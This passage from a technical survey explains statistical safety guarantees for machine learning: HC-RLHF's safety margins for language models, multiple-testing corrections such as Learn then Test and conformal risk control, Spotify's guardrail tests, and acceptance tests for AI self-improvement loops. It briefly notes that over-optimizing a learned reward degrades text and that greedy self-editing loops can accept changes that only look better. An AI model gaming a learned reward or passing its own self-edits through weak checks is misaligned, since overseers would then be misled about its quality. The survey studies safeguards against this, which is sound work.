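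The theory doesn't fix this factor. In their algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality, Thomas and colleagues multiply the predicted margin by √2 instead. They err on the high side because a prediction that is too low makes the algorithm return NSF when it could have returned a safe solution. The choice doesn't affect the Seldonian guarantee, but a factor that is too large leads to a solution that does worse on the objective.

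The regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues searches for the solution with the lowest score. If the algorithm predicts that a solution will pass, the score is its prediction error. Otherwise, the score is the largest possible squared error plus the amount by which the solution's predicted bound exceeds the limit. Any solution predicted to pass therefore beats any solution predicted to fail, and a search among failing solutions still moves towards the limit. As the data grow, the margin shrinks towards zero and the algorithm tends to choose a solution only slightly inside the limit.

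### HC-RLHF: a computed margin for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. A separate *reward model* learns to predict these choices by scoring each response, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses. Using a single score means trading helpfulness against harmlessness. Safe RLHF separates the two by using a reward model for helpfulness and limiting the average harmfulness score, which comes from a *cost model*.

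HC-RLHF (high-confidence RLHF), the 2025 method of Chittepu and colleagues, adds a safety margin to this constraint and a held-out test after training:

1. Train the reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and the cost model on comparisons of harmfulness.
2. Split the prompts into candidate data and safety data.
3. Train the language model on the candidate data to maximize the average reward under a tightened limit on cost.
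4. Generate responses to the safety prompts, score them with the cost model, and compute an upper t bound on the average cost. Return the model if the bound is at most τ, and NSF otherwise. (The printed algorithm compares the bound on the raw costs with zero, which is the same test only when τ is zero.)

Both scoring models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people choose one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, so a cost of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a cost model trained on comparisons can give an unsafe score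 to a response labelled safe.

**The tightened constraint.** During training, HC-RLHF requires

mean cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

with

K(δ) = 4 × t(B) / √B + 2 × t(nₛ) / √nₛ.

B is the number of responses in a training batch, nₛ is the number of cases in the safety data, and t(B) and t(nₛ) are the t multipliers for samples of those sizes. The constraint resembles the "mean + κ × standard deviation" rule for chance constraints, but it limits an average rather than individual outcomes, and its multiplier K shrinks as the samples grow, while κ stays the same.

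The first term of K allows for each training step using only a small batch. The second is the doubled interval from the simple Seldonian algorithm. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in their experiments, so these numbers have no theoretical basis either.

The batch term is much the larger of the two. The experiments used a δ of 10%, 4,000 safety cases, and four processors with 32 responses each. If B is the resulting 128 responses, then

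K = 4 × 1.29/√128 + 2 × 1.28/√4,000 = 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50.

Training therefore aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below τ, while the final test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations. A model that meets the training constraint on new prompts is more than 30 standard errors inside the limit and will practically never fail the final test. The training code averaged 1,024 recent costs. If B were that number, K would be 0.2, and the model would still be more than 12 standard errors inside the limit. Nearly all of the training margin is room for training noise and overfitting.

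**Training with a multiplier.** HC-RLHF turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

average reward − λ × (mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost − τ).

Training alternates between improving the language model and adjusting λ, the weight on safety. λ rises while the model breaks the tightened limit and falls towards zero when the model is inside it, so the developer doesn't have to guess the weight. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because optimizing a learned reward too hard can make the model's text worse.

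The standard deviation in the constraint has an odd side effect. The penalty on a single response with cost C works out as

λ × [C + K × ((C − c̄)² − c̄²) / (2S)],

where c̄ is the mean cost and S the standard deviation. The squared term penalizes unusual costs in both directions. With K at 0.5, the penalty is lowest for a response two standard deviations *below* the average cost, and it rises again for responses that are safer still. Few responses are that far from the average, but a larger K would bring the turning point closer.

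### The HC-RLHF experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. GPT-4o mini judged pairs of responses to 100 unseen prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also gave an overall judgement on safety-related prompts, on subjects such as crime, privacy and insults.

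| Base model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, overall on safety prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, overall on safety prompts | 35% | 45% | 20% |

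HC-RLHF leads in every row, most clearly in helpfulness. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce helpfulness gaps this large less than 1% of the time, and harmlessness gaps this large about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The safety margin can't explain the gain in helpfulness, because tightening a constraint can only lower the best attainable reward or leave it unchanged. The gain probably comes from some other difference in training, or possibly from luck in a single run, since the paper reports no repeated training runs for this comparison.

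When both responses counted as safe, the learned reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher in 70% of comparisons for Llama and 92% for Qwen. This is weaker evidence than GPT-4o mini's judgements, because HC-RLHF trained its models to score highly on that reward model.

The second experiment used Llama 3.2 3B with 72,000 training cases and 4,000 safety cases, and tested each method once at each of five limits (τ = 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). Safe RLHF broke the two strictest limits, while HC-RLHF respected all five. We would expect this pattern if a margin helps most when the limit is hard to meet. But even if the methods were equally reliable, there would be a 22% chance that both failures among the ten models came from Safe RLHF.

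The experiment also doesn't show whether the margin had to be *computed*. Safe RLHF aimed directly at each limit, so any margin might have prevented its two failures. A useful comparison would have trained Safe RLHF with a fixed margin, such as a target of −10 for a limit of −9, and measured the helpfulness of both models.

To estimate how often HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model, Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with τ set to 0 and δ to 10%. Each run used 1,000 training cases resampled from the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set.

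Thirty clean runs show with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula, that the failure rate is below 9.5%. That is just enough to support the promised 10%, but a δ of 5% would need 59 clean runs. The runs are also weak evidence about the safety test itself, because it never had an unsafe candidate to reject. They are mainly evidence that the large training margin kept the models well inside an easy limit, which Safe RLHF also met in its single trial on the larger model. A harder check would give the test many candidates slightly above τ and count how many it accepts.

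### Later work on tightened constraints

Later methods for training language models have mostly changed what the constraint limits. HC-RLHF limits an average cost, which can hide a few severe failures. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The method sorts both models' costs from lowest to highest and requires the new model's improvements to add up to at least a set amount. The sum counts only improvements, so a model could reach that amount through many slightly safer responses while its worst ones got worse. Giving more weight to higher costs reduces this risk. The trained models were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful, but the constraint includes no allowance for sampling error.

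Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint instead, fine-tuning a model so that the loss on a known safe response rises by more than 0.1 for at most 5% of safety examples. A yes/no count of these violations gives no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp that is never below the count. With their settings, a rise of 0.05 counts as half a violation, and a rise of 0.2 counts as two. The resulting safety margin depends on the shape of the ramp, not on the amount of data. They also suggest an optional fixed buffer against noise in small training batches, but it has no confidence level.

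Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models and three tasks, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses by 11 to 29 percentage points. With the constraint, the average share over three runs was below the starting model's in six of the nine combinations and above it, by at most one point, in the other three. Those three were all on the arithmetic task, where safety and accuracy conflicted most. The constraint applied to the loss rather than the harmful share, and differences of a point are within the noise of 700 test prompts. Still, the method prevented nearly all of the increase, and its results fell on both sides of the starting level, as one would expect without a confidence bound.

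The allowance for overfitting is harder to compute, but it can be computed when the search adjusts only one number. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study systems that answer a question only when their uncertainty is below a cutoff. An earlier method picks the loosest cutoff that meets the error target on the calibration data, with a small fixed reserve. Wang and colleagues construct an exact counterexample with 25 calibration cases, in which this method has an error rate of 20.8%, above the 20% target.

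Their own method starts from a cautious cutoff and uses separate data to certify its reserve η, the share of questions answered multiplied by the distance between the error rate and the target. The search may then loosen the cutoff to accept at most h further calibration cases, where approximately

(1 − target) × h ≤ N × η,

and N is the number of calibration cases plus one. The left side assumes the worst, that every newly accepted answer is wrong. However badly the search overfits, it can't use up more than the certified reserve.

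This worst-case allowance reduces the number of questions a model can answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the cautious cutoff let a 32-billion-parameter model answer 67% of questions, and the search raised this to 78%. The error rate was 8%, far below the 20% target, while the earlier method answered nearly every question with a 16% error rate. On the harder TriviaQA, one smaller model could answer 0.4% of questions. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Learn then Test, which applies a high-confidence statistical test to the cutoffs themselves. Learn then Test answered more questions in 51 of 60 settings. Its guarantee also covers the chosen cutoff with high probability, while Wang and colleagues' method controls the error only on average over calibration samples.

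## Testing several candidates and several guardrails

If a developer has 20 versions of the safety fine-tune and needs only one that passes, each extra version adds another chance of a false pass. When a single version must satisfy ten guardrails, each extra guardrail adds another chance of a false rejection but does not make a false pass more likely.

### Twenty candidates and one guardrail

Suppose all 20 versions have a true answer rate barely below 90%. Each passes a test with δ = 5% about one time in 20. If the developer tests every version on its own fresh requests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing all of them on the same 1,000 requests correlates their errors, which lowers that chance. With a correlation of 0.5 between the measured rates, it is still about 34%.

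The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of candidates, as the insulin experiment and ACCESS did, so each of the 20 versions is tested at 0.25%. The chance that any version passes falsely is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if the results are correlated. In the running example, the correction raises the required measured rate from 91.6% to 92.7%. A version with a true rate of 93% then passes 67% of the time instead of 96%, and one at 92% passes 23% of the time instead of 70%.

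Sharper corrections than Bonferroni help little here. Holm's method tests the best result at δ/20, the next at δ/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It can certify more versions than Bonferroni, but only if the best one passes the same 0.25% test. When Bonferroni certifies no version, Holm's method certifies none either, so it doesn't help a developer who needs only one.

All of this assumes that the developer fixed the list before seeing any test results. Candidates that depend on earlier results from the same data need different methods, which the next section covers.

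### Testing in a fixed order, or choosing first

In *fixed-sequence testing*, the developer ranks the candidates before looking at the test data, tests each in that order with the full δ of 5%, and stops at the first failure. No correction is necessary because the procedure can't accept any bad candidate without first accepting the earliest bad one, which happens with probability at most δ. The weakness is that one early failure prevents every later candidate from being accepted.

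The developer can also split the test data, choose the version with the best measured rate on one half, and test only that version on the other half. This single test can use the full δ, but with 500 requests the required rate is 92.4%.

The table compares these options when one version has a true rate of 93%, the other 19 are just below 90%, and the results are independent.

| Method | Chance of accepting the 93% version |
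|---|---|
| Fixed order, with the 93% version first | 96% |
| Bonferroni on all 1,000 requests | 67% |
| Choose on 500 requests, test the winner on the other 500 | about 48% |
| Fixed order, with the 93% version second | 5% |

Choosing first does worse than Bonferroni because 500 requests are enough to identify the best version only about two times in three, and the chosen version is then tested on fewer requests. Bonferroni is usually better for a short list, unless the developer has good reason to trust a particular order. But choosing first allows any number of candidates, including ones the developer invents while studying the first 500 results.

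### Learn then Test

Developers can adjust many systems after training, for example by changing a confidence cutoff or a sampling temperature. Each setting is a candidate. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains that ordinary tuning picks the setting with the best measured score, and so favours settings that scored well on the data by chance.

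Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned the corrections above into a general procedure for this problem:

1. List the settings in advance, and for each one state the hypothesis that it breaks the limit.
2. Compute a *p-value* for each setting from the held-out set. This is an upper limit on the probability of a result at least this good if the setting did break the limit.
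3. Apply a correction that keeps the probability of any false pass at or below δ, and return every setting that passes. If none passes, return nothing.

With probability at least 1 − δ, *every* returned setting respects the limit. The developer can therefore pick any of them, even by comparing their objective values on the same data. (The winner's measured objective will then look slightly too good, but the guardrail guarantee still holds.)

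Suppose the developer leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that refuses any request with a risk score above a cutoff. A lower cutoff refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The developer tries five cutoffs on 1,000 harmless requests, with the same 90% threshold and δ at 5%.

| Cutoff | Harmless requests answered | Exact binomial p-value | Hoeffding p-value | Harmful requests refused |
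|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 968 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 947 | below 0.0001 | 0.012 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 925 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 918 | 0.030 | 0.52 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 897 | 0.65 | 1 | 91% |

With exact p-values, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.01 or less and certifies the first three cutoffs. The developer would therefore choose 0.7 and refuse 81% of harmful requests. A fixed sequence from the highest cutoff to the lowest requires only 0.05 or less at each step. It also certifies 0.6, where the filter refuses 86% of harmful requests, and stops when 0.5 fails. This order is obvious because lowering the cutoff can only add refusals.

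The formula for the p-value matters even more. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out the procedure with Hoeffding's inequality, where the p-value is exp(−2n × (limit − measured loss)²) if the measured loss is below the limit. In this example, using that p-value with Bonferroni certifies only the 0.9 cutoff, which refuses 61% of harmful requests. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial calculation for yes/no losses. For graded losses, they use the smaller of two bounds, a sharper form of Hoeffding's bound and a binomial bound multiplied by e (about 2.72).

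Real grids are much larger, and Bonferroni wastes most of δ on them because neighbouring settings give nearly the same results. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also describe fixed sequences that start at several points, with δ divided among the starts, and a graphical method that moves a setting's share of δ to its neighbours once that setting passes. They tested the graphical method on an image classifier with two cutoffs and about a million combinations, using 8,000 held-out images. With δ at 10%, Bonferroni would have given each combination a share of one in ten million. The graphical method broke a limit in 10% of trials, the full rate that δ allows. A bound that held for all settings at once performed poorly in their experiments because it also had to cover settings nobody would choose.

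### Conformal risk control: a limit on the average

*Conformal risk control* gives a weaker guarantee and needs a much smaller margin. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a single adjustable setting for which greater caution never increases the loss. The filter qualifies: if the loss is 1 for a refused harmless request and 0 otherwise, raising the cutoff can only lower it. The method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

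(total loss on n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit, here 10%.

The extra B stands for the next user's request. That request and the 1,000 held-out ones come from the same source, so any of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the new one. If at most 10% of all 1,001 lead to a refusal, the new one does so with probability at most 10%. Its result is still unknown, so the method counts it as a refusal. At worst, this makes the cutoff more cautious than necessary, which does not increase the loss.

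In the running example, the method allows 99 refusals, so it needs 901 answers out of 1,000, while the high-probability test needs 916. However, the method's guarantee limits only the *expected* loss. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, the expectation covers both the held-out data and the new case. If the cutoff can take any value, a filter set this way has a true refusal rate above 10% for about 48% of held-out samples. That is close to the error rate of the point-estimate check, because both leave almost no margin below the limit.

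An experiment in the 2022 paper shows the same pattern. The task was to mark polyps in medical images while missing at most 10% of the polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration, the share of missed pixels averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. With a mean so close to the limit, many individual splits must have exceeded it, although part of the spread is noise from the 781 images used for checking.

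A limit on the average may be enough for a company that calibrates a separate filter for each of several hundred customers, because good and bad calibration draws offset each other. The guarantee from Learn then Test is more relevant to a developer who calibrates one filter and uses it for a year, because that developer has no other draws to offset a bad one.

**Losses that go up and down.** The proof fails if more caution can increase the loss. Suppose a system removes doubtful claims from an answer, and the loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. With two true claims and one false one, the loss is 33%. A stricter cutoff that removes one true claim raises it to 50%. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases where the method's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

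Their repair replaces each case's loss with the worst value it takes at that setting or any more cautious setting. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative, because different cases reach their worst values at different settings. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with averaging the losses first and then taking the worst value of the average. Averaging first never gives a higher curve, but that method compares the curve directly with α, without the correction for the new case.

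*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases the guarantee on stability instead. If adding or removing one case barely changes the risk of the chosen setting, the expected loss can exceed α only slightly. For a system that answers only when it is confident enough, the excess depends on how far the cutoff moves when one case is removed. Resampling the data gives an estimate of that distance.

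For arbitrary losses, though, the bound is loose. With 1,000 cases and 21 settings, it allows the expected loss to exceed α by up to 6.9 percentage points, so a developer would have to aim for 3.1% to ensure an average loss below 10%. Using Learn then Test with Bonferroni, a developer can accept a measured yes/no loss of 7.3% for the same number of settings and also gets the stronger guarantee. The stability approach is therefore attractive only when the loss has enough structure for a tighter bound.

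### Applications to language models

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses risk control to decide when a model should stop reasoning. One threshold stops it when it seems confident, at the risk of a wrong answer. A second stops it when confidence is not rising fast enough, at the risk of abandoning a question it would have solved. The user sets an acceptable error rate, which is easier to judge than a cutoff on an arbitrary confidence scale. A grid search over several confidence signals and their thresholds then looks for the combination that wastes the least computation within that limit. The basic proof of conformal risk control covers only one ordered family of settings, so choosing between signals on the same data requires a separate statistical correction.

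*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) controls several risks at once with an ordered series of filters. The first filter might withhold an unsafe response, and the second might add a warning to an uncertain one. The first filter that a response fails determines what happens to it, and each filter has a budget for the average loss from its interventions. Loosening an early filter sends more responses to the later ones, so the method sets the thresholds in order. It uses all but about 1/n of each budget. In a test with two safety constraints and one on uncertainty, it kept each risk close to its target and achieved a better objective than the comparison methods. One reason is that Learn then Test has to correct for every combination of thresholds, while MultiRisk uses their order. Another is that MultiRisk's guarantee is again about averages, which makes it weaker than Learn then Test's.

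The same caution applies to an experiment by Prinster and colleagues, who removed doubtful claims from a model's answers to medical questions. Their method extends conformal risk control to losses that go up and down. It starts from the safest setting and stops before the first one that fails, much like a fixed sequence. Over 25 random splits, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, often many more.

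### Moving a new policy back towards a safe one

Conformal Policy Control, the main method of Prinster and colleagues, creates its own list of candidates. Each value of the cap described earlier gives one blend of the safe policy and the optimized one. For each possible action a, the blend has a probability proportional to

min(new probability of a, β × safe probability of a),

where β is the cap.

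Suppose that, for some medical question, the safe model gives a cautious answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, while the new model gives the cautious answer 20% of the time and the detailed one 80% of the time. With the cap β set to 3, the two terms are min(0.2, 2.7) = 0.2 for the cautious answer and min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3 for the detailed one. Rescaling them to sum to one gives the detailed answer a probability of 60%. A cap of 1 lowers this to 33%, a cap of about 0.22 restores the safe model's 10%, and a cap of 8 leaves the new model unchanged.

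The developer can use the blend without retraining anything. The system samples an answer from the new model and keeps it with probability min(1, β × safe probability / new probability). Otherwise, it samples again. When β is 3, it keeps every cautious answer and 37.5% of the detailed ones.

To choose β, the method starts with the smallest cap and works upward. It estimates each blend's risk by reweighting the safe model's past results, as the 2015 policy-improvement algorithm did with its logs, and adds an allowance for the worst possible new case. It stops at the last cap before an estimate exceeds the limit. If even the smallest cap fails, the safe policy stays in place.

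The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that grows with the instability of the chosen cap. The guarantee requires a safe starting policy and users whose requests do not change over time. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation after several rounds, so the experiments used estimates. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecule design task. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With control, the infeasible share followed the chosen limit, and moderate limits (above 60%) led to slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.

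### Several guardrails that must all pass

Now suppose there is one candidate and ten guardrails, such as the answer rate, the error rate on arithmetic and the response time. The developer accepts the model only if it passes all ten tests, each with δ at 5%. A model that breaks one guardrail can be accepted only if that guardrail's test wrongly passes it, which happens with probability at most 5%. The other nine tests can only lower this chance. Dividing δ by ten would make every test unnecessarily strict.

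Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. Learn then Test handles several limits the same way, giving each setting the largest of its p-values. With 20 candidates and ten guardrails, each test therefore uses δ/20, not δ/200. For a single guardrail built from several rates, by contrast, δ had to be divided among the intervals because one bound depended on all of them being right together.

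False rejections accumulate when a candidate must pass several tests. The *power* of a test is the probability that it passes a candidate that is good by some stated amount. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, such a candidate passes all of them only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Keeping the overall power at 80% means dividing the permitted 20% false-rejection rate among the ten tests, which leaves 2% for each. Each test then needs 98% power, which takes a little more than twice the data.

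Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) prove both results for product experiments at Spotify in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. They found no earlier discussion of the power correction in the literature on online experiments, where corrections for false positives are routine. Those routine corrections suit a company that ships a change if *any* metric improves, which poorly describes a decision with guardrails.

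### Non-inferiority tests

Spotify's guardrails limit how much worse a change may be than the existing product, so Spotify uses *non-inferiority tests*. The null hypothesis is that the change has worsened the metric by at least the tolerance, and the change passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

Two related tests ask different things of the same data.

| Test | Condition | What a positive result supports |
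|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Lower bound on the change is above zero | The change improved the metric |
| Non-inferiority | Lower bound is above minus the tolerance | Any harm is smaller than the tolerance |
| Inferiority (deterioration) | Upper bound is below zero | The change made the metric worse |

A change can pass a non-inferiority test and an inferiority test at the same time. In the earlier paired comparison, the lower bound on the change was −3.6 points, which passes the non-inferiority test with a tolerance of four. The upper bound was −1.4 points, so the new model is also clearly worse than the old one. These results are consistent if the developer can accept a four-point loss. But people often find a tolerance hard to choose, and Schultzberg and colleagues recommend running both tests to protect against tolerances that are larger than necessary.

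### Spotify's shipping rule

Spotify's experimentation platform recommends shipping a change only if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one success metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.
3. No metric is significantly worse.
4. No check finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as groups whose sizes differ from the plan.

In one example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are a guardrail, in case the extra music only replaces podcasts. The share of users who experience a crash must also not get significantly worse.

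With S success metrics, any of which can justify the change, each superiority test uses δ/S, and each guardrail test uses the full δ. The tests in conditions 3 and 4 can only block a change, so they reduce power but cannot add false passes. They therefore share a separate error budget. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a summary of the paper, says that a budget of 1% has a negligible effect on the required power.

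Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the rule 100,000 times per setting, with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks. They set δ to 5% and aimed for 80% power. The table gives the share of changes that would ship under the rule in each of three designs.

| Design | Good change, all metrics independent | Good change, all metrics almost perfectly correlated | Change with no effect, least favourable case |
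|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 26% | 62% | 11% |
| δ divided among all tests | 32% | 76% | 4% |
| Spotify's corrections | 86% | 95% | 5% |

Without corrections, a harmless change passed all five independent guardrails only 33% of the time. Dividing δ among all tests, as most experimenters learn to do, left this pass rate unchanged because the guardrail tests needed more data. Spotify's design raised the rate to 87% by giving each test about 97% power. When the metrics were positively correlated, the design exceeded its power target and so used more data than necessary.

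The last column comes from a case with independent success metrics and closely correlated guardrails. With five uncorrected success metrics, a useless change had five chances to look good, and the guardrails rarely stopped it. When the guardrails were also independent, the uncorrected design shipped useless changes just 4.7% of the time, but only because it blocked most changes of any kind.

The simulation includes only cases in which all guardrails are at their tolerances or none is harmed. It leaves out the case where a false pass is most likely, a real improvement with one guardrail exactly at its tolerance and the others unharmed. The proof covers that case, in which the chance of shipping can come close to the full 5%.

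More elaborate corrections that exploit correlations could save some data, but Schultzberg and colleagues found little benefit with five success metrics and five guardrails unless the correlations were strong. A more common problem, in their experience, is that teams leave a metric out of the guardrails because it would need too large a sample, then look at it anyway when they decide. The metric then influences the decision, but nobody has controlled the resulting error rates.

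## Repeated accept-or-reject decisions in self-improvement loops

The corrections for several candidates assume that the developer has listed them all before testing begins. A self-improving system can't list them in advance, because it proposes a change to its own prompt, tools or code, tests it, keeps or discards it, and then proposes another change based on that decision. A loop can run for hundreds of rounds on one small held-out set. The usual rule is *greedy acceptance*, which repeats the point-estimate check each round and keeps a change if it scores better than the current version.

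Most of the methods below test whether a change improves an average score. The same tests work for a guardrail if the developer replaces "better than the current version" with "worse by less than the tolerance".

### Why the winning score is too high

When several candidates take the same noisy test, the one with the best score is probably both good and lucky. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model it for a single round in which the system writes K candidates. The measured gain of each candidate over the current version is

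measured gain = true gain + c + u.

The error c comes from the current version's own luck on the test items, so all the candidates share it. The error u is specific to each candidate. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of s, the candidate-specific errors have a standard deviation of e, and both are normal. On fresh test items, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate then exceeds its true gain by an average of

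κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen).

For example, suppose four prompt rewrites have true gains with a standard deviation of three points, and they disagree with each other about as often as those in Hu and Tang's runs. With 16 test items, e is about 5.6 points, and the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by 5.1 points on average. With 256 items, e falls to 1.4 points and the overestimate to 0.6.

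Greedy acceptance, which accepts only candidates with a positive measured gain, overestimates gains more when most proposals are harmful. A candidate that is truly worse by one standard error is accepted 16% of the time, and when it is, its measured gain is on average 1.5 standard errors too high.

Harmful proposals were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (the TREC dataset), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting.

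Hu and Tang then ran a study with a plan fixed in advance. For each of four combinations of model and task, they ran eight greedy loops at each number of selection items. Each loop reused the same selection items in every round, and the researchers tested its final instruction on 600 other items. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 other items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 selection items, the score on the selection items rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the 600 other items fell by 0.6 points.

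For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, the model predicted an average overestimate of 9.0 points, and the average observed in the loops was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were off by several points. Later rounds differ because the current version won by luck, and a new candidate has to beat its inflated score. This makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Lock-in may keep out some bad changes, but it may also preserve a version that was merely lucky.

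Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop has never used gives a more accurate estimate of the gain. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. An error of 5.7 points is still far too large to certify a 90% limit.

### Why reuse voids an ordinary bound

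*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false acceptances in a loop: picking the best of several candidates, testing in many rounds, and writing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same data. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of candidates and rounds but not for the dependence on earlier results, because each test it combines assumes that the candidate was chosen without regard to the test data.

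A small calculation shows how much harm this dependence can do. Suppose a model's true rate of answering harmless requests is just under 90%, and a loop tries 20 small edits to its prompt, testing each on the same 1,000 requests. Each edit changes the result on a different set of eight requests, with gains and losses equally likely, so no edit affects the true rate. Greedy acceptance keeps an edit if it gains more requests than it loses. Because the loop discards edits that don't raise the count, each proposal adds about 1.1 requests on average. After 20 proposals, the count has risen from about 900 to about 922, which exceeds the 916 needed to pass under the Clopper–Pearson bound.

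The proposer in this example received only 20 verdicts, with no scores or test requests, so hiding the scores is not enough to keep the bound valid. Using fresh requests in every round would keep it valid, but a loop of 200 rounds would then need 200,000 requests.

### Tests that can stop at any time

In the betting test described earlier, the gambler's money is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the change is no improvement. That test used only the final sum, but Ville's inequality shows that if the change is no improvement, a gambler who starts with $1 also has at most a one-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching $20. The developer can therefore check the total after every request and accept the change as soon as it reaches $20. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*. An ordinary 5% test is not anytime-valid, because a developer who repeated it after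 every request indefinitely would eventually accept a worthless change.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies this idea to self-improvement loops. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. On each of these, the gambler bets half the money on the new version, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the change if the money reaches $20 and rejects it if the questions run out first. Eight straight wins are enough, but one early loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

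The fixed stake makes PACE poor at detecting small gains. The money tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the contested questions. A version that wins 55% of them is a real improvement, but it would reach $20 only about 15% of the time, even with unlimited questions.

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each candidate, not for the whole run, so it could accept up to ten of 200 worthless proposals on average. The proof also assumes that the candidate does not depend on the test questions, but Shawn's loops reuse the same 40 questions throughout. Shawn treats the effect of that reuse as an empirical question that the theorem does not cover.

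In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompts of two small models, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Over five runs per model, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on 120 other questions. PACE made one change per run, always the right one, but five correct runs are still consistent with an error rate of up to 45%. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. PACE made almost no changes, while greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance.

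### Limiting the chance of any bad acceptance

Running a test k times can raise the chance of a bad result to kδ, as the Seldonian algorithms showed. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep it at δ for the whole run by making later tests stricter. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) replaces the proof with a statistical test. One of its schedules gives test number k a failure probability of

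δ / (k(k + 1)).

If test k is allowed an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)) and δ is 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the loop runs, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. The chance that the loop ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5%, provided each test is valid given everything that happened before it. The developer can ensure this by drawing fresh data for each test after choosing the candidate.

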